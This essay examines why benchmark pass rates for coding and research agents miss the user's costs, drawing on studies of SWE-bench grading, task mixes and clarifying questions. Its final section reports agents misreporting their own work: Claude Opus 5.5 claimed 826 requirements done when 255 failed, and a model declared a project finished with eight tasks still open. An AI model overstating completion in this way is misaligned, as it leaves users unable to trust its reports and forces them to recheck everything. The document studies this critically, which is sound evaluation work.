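# Why Passing Benchmarks Does Not Show That a Coding or Research Agent Is Useful to Its User

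## What a benchmark score counts and what it leaves out

A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming job in steps, using tools such as a file editor and a command line. Someone describes a bug or a missing feature. The agent searches the project's files, edits some of them, runs the program, reads the error messages, tries again, and finally returns a change to the code. A research agent works the same way with web search and documents, and returns an answer or a report. The user is the person who directs the agent and decides whether to accept its work. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for coding, and Codex is OpenAI's.

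Developers and buyers mostly compare agents by their pass rates on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic grader, and the pass rate is the share of tasks whose final result the grader accepts. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which companies had come to routinely use outside benchmark scores when choosing a model. But the pass rate doesn't measure the user's work of explaining the task, correcting the agent when it goes wrong, reviewing its output and discarding some of it. An agent could score well and still take up more of its user's time than it saves.

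### One task from start to score

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, which later coding benchmarks have largely copied. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes, submitted for review) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the pull requests that had been accepted, resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after each change and discarded the cases where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

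One of these tasks, django__django-11099, comes from Django, a framework for building websites. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported that Django accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. The two patterns that check usernames ended in `$`, which in Python matches at the end of a text and also just before a final line break. Grosse proposed a pattern ending in `\Z`, which matches only at the end, and called the change trivial.

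An agent attempting this task receives the text of the report and the repository (all of Django's code as it stood before the fix), but not the tests. It has to find the right file, edit it and submit a patch, which lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that the reference patch, the human-written change that originally solved the problem, alters two lines.

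1. The grader resets the repository to its state before the fix and installs it in a prepared environment.
2. It adds the tests that came with the human fix.
3. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch is malformed, the grader attempts an automatic repair, and if that fails too the task scores zero.
4. It runs the tests and compares each result with a stored list.

The stored list has two parts. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass on the new code. For example, the copy of Django's *test_validators.py* that Debian distributes with a later release includes a name ending in a line break among those that each validator must reject. The old pattern accepts that name, so a test containing it fails until `\Z` is in place. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the change and must still pass. The same file checks, for instance, that Django rejects passwords that are too short or too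 common, and a careless edit might stop it from doing so. According to Jimenez and colleagues, the median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. The pass rate is the share of tasks solved, so an agent that solves 166 out of 500 tasks has a pass rate of 33.2%. The wording of the patch does not matter. Grosse's suggestion differed slightly from the fix that Django adopted, and either would pass.

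Near misses get no credit. Jimenez and colleagues sorted the patches that applied cleanly into six outcomes. Some patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else, some fixed part of it and broke nothing, some had no effect, and some only did damage. All of these score zero. One failed patch was for Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, which was formatting a heading wrongly when a certain setting was on. The model edited the right function but wrote it as though the setting were always on, so the patch failed a test with the setting off. A user who noticed could probably have corrected this with one sentence, but the benchmark includes no user feedback, so the patch scores the same as an empty one.

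### Grading research

Research agents need other graders, since nobody can run a test suite on a report. Some benchmarks use questions with short, checkable answers, such as a name, a date or a quantity. The grader compares the agent's answer with the stored one, and the pass rate is calculated as it is in coding. For longer work, the benchmark's makers write a rubric, which is a fixed list of weighted criteria. A person or a model judge (a language model that acts as grader) then decides which criteria the report meets. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If a rubric gives three points for finding the right clinical trial, two for its sample size and one for its main weakness, a report that omits only the weakness scores 5/6, or 83%.

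A rubric allows partial credit, which SWE-bench does not, but whoever writes it fixes the criteria in advance and may leave out how much effort a reader needs to find and check the points. The choice of grading method can also change which model ranks first. AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, gives one score for meeting written requirements and another for head-to-head comparison. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 meets the requirements more often than Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus ranks slightly higher head to head, 1,800 to 1,785. That gap is too small to show which model people would rather work with.

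### What the user spends

To get the Django patch from an agent, a user would first have to write a request like Grosse's report, which identifies both faulty patterns, explains the quirk behind them and supplies a working replacement. Anyone who can write that has already done most of the job. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, fairly reply to critics of such tasks that real bug reports often suggest a fix, but writing such a report is still work that the pass rate leaves out. For SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, Scale AI had people rewrite the task statements so that no information was missing. One statement, reprinted in Raykar's *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?*, has twelve detailed requirements, with the names of functions and files. Outside a benchmark, the user would have to write these requirements, and users often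 send something much vaguer.

A benchmark score also leaves out how much correction an agent needs. In SWE-bench, the agent gets the issue text and no further feedback. Django's own contributor had a reviewer, who objected that the tests did not cover a line break at the start of a name. The contributor found that the original start of the pattern already handled that case, restored it, and kept `\Z` at the end. The benchmark includes only the outcome of this exchange. Testing the final patch cannot distinguish an agent that needs no such comments from one that needs five rounds of them.

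Tests also do not measure how much work it takes to review a patch. A patch that rewrites a whole file could pass the same tests as one that changes two lines and takes a minute to read. Tests do not measure how well the code fits the project either. Jimenez and colleagues noticed that the models of 2023 ignored the conventions of the surrounding code, and they warned that tests alone were not enough because generated code was often less readable and less efficient than human code. In *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?*, Reiter adds that benchmarks leave out security and the time developers lose debugging code they did not write. Maintainers, who decide what enters a project, do reject patches that pass every test.

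Finally, a benchmark score leaves out whether an agent warns its user about patches that may be wrong. Suppose two agents each have a pass rate of 80%, so that twenty of every hundred patches are wrong. The first agent gives no warnings, and its user, who doesn't have the grader's hidden tests, has to check all hundred. The second marks twenty-five patches as doubtful, including all the wrong ones. If those warnings proved reliable, its user would have to check only those twenty-five.

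A little arithmetic puts these costs together. Let d be the time the user would need to do the job alone, and p the chance that the agent's final work is right. Let w be the time spent writing the request, c the time spent on corrections and r the time spent on review. If the user catches every failure and then does the job by hand, the expected saving is

p × d − (w + c + r).

A benchmark estimates p only for the case where c is zero, and does not measure the other terms. For a thirty-minute job with p at 0.8, the first term is 24 minutes. If the user spends ten minutes writing, six correcting and eight reviewing, the agent saves no time. The formula also overstates the agent's benefit, because users do not catch every failure.

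Overheads matter most on small jobs, and SWE-bench consists mainly of small jobs. Brand and Denain report that in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used subset of 500 tasks, annotators rated 39% as taking an experienced engineer under fifteen minutes and another 52% as taking fifteen minutes to an hour. Even a flawless agent saves less than fifteen minutes on a fifteen-minute job. If the job would take the user a week, the overheads may be minor by comparison, in which case the pass rate is a much better measure of how useful the agent is.

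### Leaked answers, faulty tests and the missing user

People may distrust coding benchmarks because they think the model saw the answers in training, the tests are faulty, or the measurement doesn't involve a user. Each problem needs a different fix. The history of SWE-bench Verified mostly concerns the first two.

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench, to remove bad tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewing each one. A serious objection from any reviewer was enough to remove a task, and 68.3% were removed. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks, and scores on them became a standard figure in model launches.

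On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to stop too. Its reviewers had examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found material faults in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required an implementation detail that the description did not state. One task required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, which made many valid solutions crash before the tests began. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that was not in the description. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of all 500 tasks, even if the other 362 have no faults. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had put the error rate at 5 to 10%.

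In the same announcement, OpenAI also gives the Django username task as an example of leakage. Given only the task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the reference patch word for word, including line numbers. OpenAI got similar results from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on other tasks. Leakage raises scores and over-strict tests lower them, but leakage can also help a model pass an over-strict test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests require but the description omits, and it named the Django version that introduced the parameter.

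OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew that recommendation too within five months, on 8 July according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken, some because their tests accept incomplete fixes. Pass rates on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

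Even a benchmark built from private tasks that no model has seen, with tests that every correct solution passes and every incorrect one fails, would leave out the user. The grader would score a finished patch as one or zero, whether someone had spent five minutes or an afternoon getting it. Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail", under which a published score would come with the results of manual review, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leakage, and a second score on any cleaner subset. This sensible proposal would do much to address leaks and bad tests, but the audit trail would not tell a buyer how often users had to correct the agent.

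### Why people use pass rates anyway

Building a good benchmark takes a lot of human labour, as Raykar found after looking into several, but the makers do most of that work once. After that, automatically grading a new model takes only the computing time to run the model and the tests. Raykar thinks this is why most coding evaluations check whether code passes unit tests, and it is hard to see how anyone could grade dozens of models on hundreds of tasks each without automatic grading.

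A benchmark score is also repeatable, because the code, environment and tests stay fixed and an outsider can rerun them. In February 2026 the SWE-bench team ran the current models through one small harness of its own. The programmer Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the results because the labs had not reported them themselves. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) likewise runs every model in the same set-up. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on one version of SWE-bench, depending on the harness, so pass rates are much less comparable when each company uses its own.

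Benchmark scores are also hard to dispute, because a test passes or fails regardless of who is selling the model. When the test itself is wrong, a critic can point to the line at fault, whereas a satisfaction rating gives a critic much less to check. OpenAI's reviewers could make their case against the tests this way, and it is part of why Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

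Pass rates have also reflected real progress. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench tasks. By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%. The second set is easier and some of the answers had leaked, but that is unlikely to explain a fortyfold rise. Code that does not work is rarely useful, so users have good reason to care about pass rates.

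### Where the coding benchmarks stand in late 2026

The headline figures now come from newer tests. Franzen's account of Anthropic's launch comparison of 9 November 2026 gives the following pass rates.

| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |

Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 requires a patch to be good enough to merge into a real open-source project, so its score measures some of the fit that SWE-bench left out. The comparison between Fable and Carbon is not quite even, since Fable ran at a higher effort setting. The comparison also predates the newer models in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In September, the independent tester Artificial Analysis found a similar order. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scores model and harness as a pair, and puts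 Fable 5.1 in Claude Code at 70 on the company's Coding Agent Index and GPT-6 Astra in Codex at 67.

Costs have begun to appear next to scores. Fable 5.2 at its High setting averaged $6.72 a task on FrontierCode, while Opus 5.5, at half the price per token, averaged $12.82 at its Max setting for nearly the same result. At Max, Fable cost $44.70 a task and did worse than at the next setting down, which was cheaper. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, from Artificial Analysis, lists 44.1 minutes and $26.54 per task on a broader index. These figures measure the agent's running time and cost, not the user's time and effort. Franzen's only evidence on the user's side is testimonials that Anthropic selected for the launch. Franzen draws from them two things that engineering teams could measure themselves: how long a change takes to get through review, and how often someone has to step in and redirect the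 agent.

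## How benchmark tasks differ from what users ask for

A pass rate is an average over the tasks in a benchmark, so it is a poor guide to requests that the benchmark leaves out. Suppose agent A succeeds on 80% of bug fixes and new features but only 50% of other requests, while agent B succeeds on 70% of fixes and features and 80% of other requests. If fixes and features make up 94% of a benchmark's tasks, A scores 78.2% and B scores 70.6%. But for a user who asks for fixes and features only 45% of the time, A succeeds on 63.5% of requests and B on 75.5%. The benchmark would rank the wrong agent first for this user even if its grading were flawless. The agents are invented, but the two mixes of tasks are close to real ones.

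### What developers ask for

In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) studied 4,782 sessions from JetBrains, a company that makes programming editors. A session is one conversation between a developer and the editor's agent. In 50.9% of sessions, the developer sent only one message, which is also all an agent gets in SWE-bench. The researchers focused on the 33% with at least three messages because they wanted to study interactive work.

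A language model sorted the messages into 16 types. New features (54.7%) and bug fixes (39.1%) together make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Among the developers' messages, 18.9% asked for new features and 25.9% for bug fixes. In the longer sessions, another 6.1% asked how the project's own code worked and 9.7% were general programming questions. Developers also asked the agent to plan changes, review code, refactor it (improve its structure without changing what it does) and run commands or tests.

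Three models agreed on only 76.1% of the labels, on average, and there was no human-labelled set to check them against, so the smaller shares are uncertain. But the gap between 45% and 94% is probably too wide for mislabelling to explain.

Developers also moved between types of request within a session. A session that opened with a feature request often continued with a question about existing behaviour, some planning or a request for review. The first message averaged 30.7 words and later ones 16 to 19, so the agent presumably needed the earlier conversation to understand many of the later messages.

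Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, found a similar spread in 74,998 messages that users of two other coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, had saved in public repositories. Only 5.9% of messages asked for something new, while 24.8% asked for changes to existing or half-finished code and 19.2% sought information or advice. These figures are not directly comparable with JetBrains's because the categories differ and a message could have several labels. Users also tended to repeat the same type of request. After a message of any type, another of that type was at least 1.8 times as likely as usual. The runs were short, though, and even requests to modify code, the most persistent type, averaged only 1.57 in a row.

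Slinko and colleagues also applied their classifier to 1,000 sessions from each of three public collections, again keeping only sessions with at least three messages. SpecStory, the source of Tang's data, most resembled the JetBrains data but had more planning. DataClaw consisted mostly of commands and short operational messages. Execution and planning dominated in SWE-chat, although the paper *SWE-chat* (2026), which uses its own categories, lists understanding existing code as the most common specific request. Opening messages in Tang's data averaged 1,003 characters, several times the length of those at JetBrains.

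### Changing the conversation but keeping the tests

Building a new interactive benchmark for every group of users would be expensive. Slinko and colleagues instead propose SWE-TaskFlow, a method for adapting an existing benchmark. It keeps the repository, the requested change and the tests, but replaces the single issue text with a series of messages.

1. A language model splits the issue into three messages, each of which the agent can act on. It must keep every requirement, add none, and copy technical details word for word. After this and other checks, 700 of the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks remained.
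2. A model writes up to three questions about how the repository behaves. Each has a hidden reference answer and a script that produces evidence for it in a clean copy of the code. This excludes questions such as why someone chose a particular design.
3. A search program chooses how many questions to include and where to put them, so that the whole set resembles the target sessions as closely as possible.

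Resemblance has three parts: session length (L), message type (T) and the transitions from one type to the next (R). For each part the method compares the target's distribution P with the benchmark's distribution Q and computes

S = 1 − JSD(P, Q).

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. The overall score is

100 × (S_L × S_T × S_R)^(1/3).

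Since the parts are multiplied, a complete mismatch in one makes the score zero. The original SWE-Bench Pro scores zero because all its tasks have one message, while every session in the target has at least three. This mismatch comes from filtering out the shorter sessions, since half of the real sessions also had one message. Splitting the issues raises the score to 59.6, and adding questions raises it to 77.8. Even then, 445 of the 700 tasks have no questions, and the method cannot yet add requests for planning, review or refactoring. There is no settled way to automatically check an agent's response to planning or review requests.

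The paper's pilot ran four models on all 700 tasks in the same small harness, three times with the whole issue and three times with the split version. Splitting roughly doubled the agent's cost. The share of tasks solved rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by about as much as it varied between identical runs. The pilot included no significance tests, and the paper treats these shifts as directional only.

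In the pilot, the score from a single message predicted fairly well how many tasks the agent would solve when the same information arrived in three steps. It did not predict the cost. A task that cost $5 with the full issue would have cost about $10 in steps. A published cost per task is therefore hard to interpret unless the publisher also states how the agent received the task. The result may not hold elsewhere, as Slinko and colleagues cite earlier experiments on smaller programming problems in which splitting the information consistently changed performance. Because the messages were fixed in advance, nobody reacted to the agent's mistakes, so the pilot cannot show how well an agent takes correction.

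The four models answered between 69.8% and 83.0% of the repository questions correctly. The authors report these figures next to the pass rates but make no claim about how the two are related. The pilot doesn't establish whether agents that are good at fixing code are also good at explaining it. If they are, the narrow choice of tasks matters less than the example of agents A and B suggests.

### The same task in a user's words

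People also write real requests differently from benchmark issues. In *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), Garg, Steenhoek and Huang rewrote formal benchmark issues as users might phrase them, following patterns in real developer interactions. The rewritten request is less specific, and the agent still receives it as one message. Kim, Gwon and colleagues point out in *RealSWE* (2026) that rewriting an issue this way changes several things at once, so it is hard to tell whether a change in score comes from the missing facts or the casual tone.

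Kim and colleagues compared 718 real opening requests from SWE-chat with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. They found that 88% of the real requests stated only the problem, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the benchmark statements. They then shortened and rephrased 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests, without changing the tests.

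All seven models tested solved fewer tasks, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and MiniMax M3 from 34.1% to 30.1%. The missing information seems to have caused the drop, because in a further test with four of the models, casual wording made no significant difference when all the information was kept. The ranking also changed slightly. MiMo V2.5 Pro, which cost about 40% as much per task as Qwen3.7 Plus, went from one point behind it to half a point ahead.

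None of the seven was a frontier model, and stronger models may be better at filling in missing details. The unchanged tests are a bigger problem. Jain, in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, argues that most requests from developers are loose enough to allow many valid solutions, while public benchmarks often accept only a narrow set. Some of the lost 6.4 points may therefore come from sensible answers that the tests rejected but a user might have been happy with.

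### Benchmarks made from real sessions

An obvious remedy is to take the tasks from real sessions. In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta by pairing developers' exact prompts with the code changes they accepted, and used tests from Meta's own codebase as graders. In the resulting benchmark, no type of task makes up more than a quarter of the total, and refactoring and feature requests are more common than bug fixes.

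A benchmark drawn entirely from real use has 132 tasks, selected from tens of thousands of candidate changes. One filter discards requests for explanations, documentation or purely visual changes, because tests cannot grade them reliably. The benchmark also includes only conversations with a single prompt. These restrictions removed many of the requests that issue-based benchmarks also lack.

The SessionFarmer method in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) starts from longer sessions. It works out which messages and code changes belong to one task and adds quality rubrics to the tests. But its output is still a self-contained task statement, so the agent doesn't receive the original series of messages.

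Cursor's internal benchmark, CursorBench, keeps more of the variety in users' requests. According to Epoch AI, its tasks include understanding a codebase, planning and code review as well as editing. Jain says that the tasks come from sessions of Cursor's own engineers, with deliberately short descriptions, and that agents do the grading. The company refreshes the set every few months. Jain also reports that CursorBench rankings match developers' experience in the live product better than public benchmarks do. A better sample should have this result, but Cursor produced both the benchmark and the measures of developers' experience, and Kim and colleagues note that outsiders cannot inspect or use the tasks.

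### Work other than programming

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) collected 43 benchmarks of agents for all kinds of work, with 72,342 tasks in total. They had a language model match a sample of the tasks to the occupations and skills in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of work. Human annotators agreed with the matches about 90% of the time.

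Wang and colleagues found that benchmark tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but management accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark tasks. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. Many tasks involve getting information or working with computers, and very few involve dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues think this is largely because benchmark makers favour tasks that are easy to state and check. They recommend covering neglected kinds of work, making tasks as complex as real work, and scoring intermediate steps as well as the end result.

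The difference in subject matter between benchmark tasks and users' requests matters when people treat a high coding score as evidence that an agent would be good at drafting a contract or planning a budget. Someone choosing a coding agent can ignore most of this difference, because a coding benchmark doesn't need to cover contract law.

There is less evidence on research agents. *AgentDisCo* (2026) finds the queries in existing deep-research benchmarks too narrow, since most are requests for things like scientific reports or consulting-style solutions. It offers another set based on the clicks, comments and browsing of 10,000 active users of Rednote, a social media platform. Those queries are guesses about what people would like to know, not questions anyone asked. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) has better evidence because it uses more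 than 200,000 real queries to Asta, an AI research assistant for scientists. Besides searching, Asta's users asked for help with drafting and with finding gaps in research. A benchmark of questions with short stored answers would not test either of these tasks.

### How developers expect an agent to behave

Users also care about how an agent does a task, and some write their preferences in a rule file. This is a text file of standing instructions that many coding agents read, and the harness adds it to the user's prompts. Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) collected 91 such files at a large technology company for *From Correctness to Collaboration*. They analysed 15 by hand, then used a language model to apply their categories to the rest. They identified four expectations, covering 15 behaviours.

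| Expectation | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Adhere to standards and processes | Follow established best practices; follow the project's workflows and conventions |
| Ensure code quality and reliability | Keep to the code style; write readable, maintainable code; build robust, fast software |
| Solve problems effectively | Learn the project's context before acting; check its own work; work in small steps; stick to the task; infer intent from context; learn from examples |
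| Collaborate with the user | Communicate effectively; ask for help when unsure; plan together and weigh trade-offs; learn from feedback |

Developers often did not mention correctness, apparently because they took it for granted. One rule was to "make the smallest possible code change" and then run the tests. An agent could break this rule without being penalised on SWE-bench.

Dong and colleagues also interviewed 15 experienced engineers, who wanted agents to learn on the job as a junior colleague would. One had reviewed about 1,500 code changes and wanted an agent to apply the lessons from those reviews to new changes. The researchers also analysed 488 prompts to a tool for building quick prototypes. Its users asked more often for attractive interfaces and explanations, and made fewer demands about code quality. An agent that carefully explains each step might therefore suit hobbyists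 but annoy professionals, some of whom had explicitly banned chatty replies.

The rule files and interviews come from a single company. People probably also write rules about whatever an agent last got wrong, so the files are better evidence of what annoys developers than of what matters most to them. The framework is a list of things to evaluate, and the paper includes no agent scores based on it.

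### Whose requests should a benchmark match?

Someone could object that JetBrains users, SWE-chat users and people building prototypes want different things, so a new mix of benchmark tasks would be as arbitrary as the current one, and that bug fixes are at least easy to check.

Slinko and colleagues agree that "there is no universal realistic coding-agent benchmark". They propose that a benchmark name its intended use by stating which users and product it covers, which sessions count, and when they were measured. The choice of sessions matters because including the one-message sessions at JetBrains would produce a different target. The date matters because users' habits change along with the models. A benchmark maker without usage data could use the closest public collection if it says so. Rare but serious requests, such as commands that delete data, would go in a separate test with its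 own score, because a set matched to everyday use would contain hardly any of them.

This seems right, and stating the intended use takes almost no effort. But a benchmark can match how often users make each kind of request without reflecting how much each is worth. A count of messages gives a one-line question the same weight as a feature that would take a developer a week, though a buyer may care much more about the feature. Slinko and colleagues acknowledge that their method could give too much weight to low-value work.

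Companies that know what users ask for tend to keep the sessions private. JetBrains released only aggregate statistics, and Meta's benchmark contains proprietary code. Slinko and colleagues suggest publishing the distributions of session lengths, message types and transitions with each benchmark, which would not expose any individual session. A buyer could then run the same classifier on its own developers' messages and compare the results. If most of its developers' messages were questions and requests for review, the buyer would have good reason to give less weight to a score based on fixes and features.

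## Misread tasks and questions the agent does not ask

Even when users want exactly what benchmarks cover, such as a bug fix or a new feature, their requests rarely contain everything the agent needs to know. A request is underspecified when it leaves out information needed to know what the user wants. The agent fills the gaps with assumptions, and each later step builds on them. Often nobody compares the agent's reading with the user's until the user reviews the finished work, when a misreading is hardest to fix.

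### A misreading that passes its tests

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to add a button that exports last month's orders to a spreadsheet. The export is for an accountant, who works out the tax from the date each customer paid. The owner takes this for granted and doesn't mention it. The shop's database records both the date each order was placed and the date it was paid for. The agent uses the date the order was placed, which is a reasonable guess. In early December the database contains these three orders.

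| Order | Placed | Paid | In the agent's November export | In the export the owner wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 October | 2 November | No | Yes |
| B | 12 November | 12 November | Yes | Yes |
| C | 29 November | 3 December | Yes | No |

The agent also writes a test that creates the three orders, runs the export for November and checks that the file contains B and C. The test passes, but it would fail on the code the owner wanted. A test with only order B would pass under either reading, so it wouldn't show which one the agent had chosen. More tests would not help if the agent based them all on the same assumption.

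When the owner reviews the work, they click the button and get a spreadsheet with plausible totals. By then the agent may have reused the same function for a sales chart and a monthly email. No one notices the mistake until the accountant's figures don't match the bank statement, and then someone has to trace the difference through all three features. The owner could have answered in a few seconds if the agent had asked at the start whether to use the order date or the payment date.

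The hidden tests in SWE-bench come from people who knew what the fix was supposed to do, so the tests would have a fair chance of catching a mistake like this, but the shop owner has no such tests. Asking about the dates would not help an agent in SWE-bench, because nobody is there to answer.

### Removing details and allowing questions

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much an agent's performance drops when details are missing and how much of that loss it can recover by asking questions. They had GPT-4o shorten all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, keeping the technical terms but removing most of the detail. They then ran six models in three settings.

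1. In the Full setting, the agent gets the original issue and cannot ask questions.
2. In the Hidden setting, it gets the shortened issue and cannot ask questions.
3. In the Interaction setting, it gets the shortened issue and has to question a simulated user. This is GPT-4o with the original issue and a list of the files that need changing. If a detail is missing from both, the simulated user replies that it doesn't have the information.

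Every model solved significantly more tasks with questions than without, by up to 74% in relative terms, but significantly fewer than with the original issue (the Full setting). Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 about 80%, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Shares of the Full score make the recovery look larger than it is. A model that scored 50% with the full issue, 30% without the details and 40% with questions would have reached 80% of its Full score but regained only half of what it had lost.

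The prompt in this experiment required the agents to ask questions, because the models almost never asked otherwise. In a second experiment, questions were optional. The researchers randomly gave each agent either the original or the shortened issue, with a neutral, moderate or strong suggestion that it could ask. Ideally, an agent would ask about the shortened issues but not the originals, which were complete. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of shortened issues on which the agent failed to ask, and the second is the share of original issues on which it asked.

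| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked clarifying questions, even when the prompt strongly encouraged it to. Yet it performs about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on the ordinary SWE-bench, so a buyer who compared only pass rates would not have seen this difference. Llama made the opposite mistake and asked about nearly everything when encouraged.

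The shortened issues gave the agent less information than most real ones do, since Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally vague issues keep more code snippets and error messages. The simulated user may also have been more cooperative than a busy person. The second experiment counted only questions the agent asked in its first three turns, although the researchers say that models that don't engage early rarely do so later.

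All six models are now obsolete, and the evidence on their successors is patchier. *AM-Bench* (2026) removes information from tasks and runs newer models in several harnesses, and some of these models do ask for what is missing. In one run, a GPT model in Codex that had to filter bank transactions asked which company to look for, where to save the result and what format to use. But leaving the model to decide whether to ask still seems unreliable. *CONTRA* (2026), which tests ways of choosing questions on agents built with GPT-5.5 and other 2026 models, notes that methods that leave this decision to the model often miss necessary questions. Agents also seldom ask questions in recorded sessions with real users.

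### The same facts, a few at a time

Some users supply the missing facts only after the agent has started. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) studies this by cutting complete instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards". The first shard gives the general aim, and each later one adds a single fact or condition. A simulated user reveals the shards over the course of a conversation.

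Across six kinds of task, fifteen models performed on average 39% worse when they received the instruction in shards over several messages than when they received it all at once. When the researchers put all the shards into one message, the models did nearly as well as with the original wording, so the rewording did not cause the drop. The models tended to guess at missing facts, give a full answer too early, and then rely on that answer even after new facts contradicted it. The shop owner might have the same problem if the payment dates came up only in a third message, after the agent had already built the export around order dates.

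These models answered in a chat, where they could not explore a repository or run tests, and newer models have replaced them. The closest thing to a 2026 repeat with coding agents is the three-message pilot by Slinko and colleagues, which found no consistent drop. Newer models may partly explain this. The agent could also act on each message as it arrived, whereas the first shard in the chat study may state an aim that nobody could achieve without the later shards. Together, the two studies fit the idea that late information does the most harm when the agent has already had to guess.

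### Requirements scattered among 26 colleagues

In a company, there may be no one person who can answer all of an agent's questions. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a software company around 101 development assignments, each in a different real repository. The agent starts with a brief handoff and has to piece together the requirements from workplace records and from 26 simulated colleagues, each of whom has only part of the information.

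Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, reports that the handoff averages a little over 200 words, about six colleagues hold the requirements, and the agent has eight hours. The reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files, compared with two lines for the Django fix. According to Antipov (2026), in *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны*, some of the documents are traps that describe solutions the team rejected long ago or contradict what developers wrote in the chat. Colleagues may also pass a question on to someone else or put off answering it.

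Eleven models attempted the assignments, and only two completed more than one.

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The two columns are consistent because an assignment counts as complete only if the agent meets every requirement and breaks nothing that worked before. Suppose an assignment has six requirements and the agent has a 63% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all six is 0.63^6, or about 6%. Even with a 90% chance on each requirement, its chance of meeting all six would be only about 53%.

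This simple model fits the first result but not the next one. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start, it passed almost 79% of the fail-to-pass tests. By the same arithmetic it should have completed about 24% of the assignments, but it completed exactly as many as before. Seed Evolving also improved by about 16 points without completing any more assignments. The extra passes must have come mostly in assignments where something else still failed. So missing information accounts for a good share of the failed tests, but large jobs probably also contain some part that these agents get wrong even when they know what to build.

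The criterion is strict. Few managers would say an engineer had failed after delivering 95% of a large feature, since they could ask for the rest. But most of GPT-6 Astra's unfinished assignments were probably not close to complete. If 62.9% is an average over assignments, the 93 incomplete ones averaged about 60%.

Partial work is also much less useful when the user can't tell which part is missing. In its final reports, Claude Opus 5.5 listed 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them failed their tests. The reports don't show which ones failed, so a user would have to check all 826. Antipov writes that in one project the model declared the work finished while its notes still contained eight unresolved tasks.

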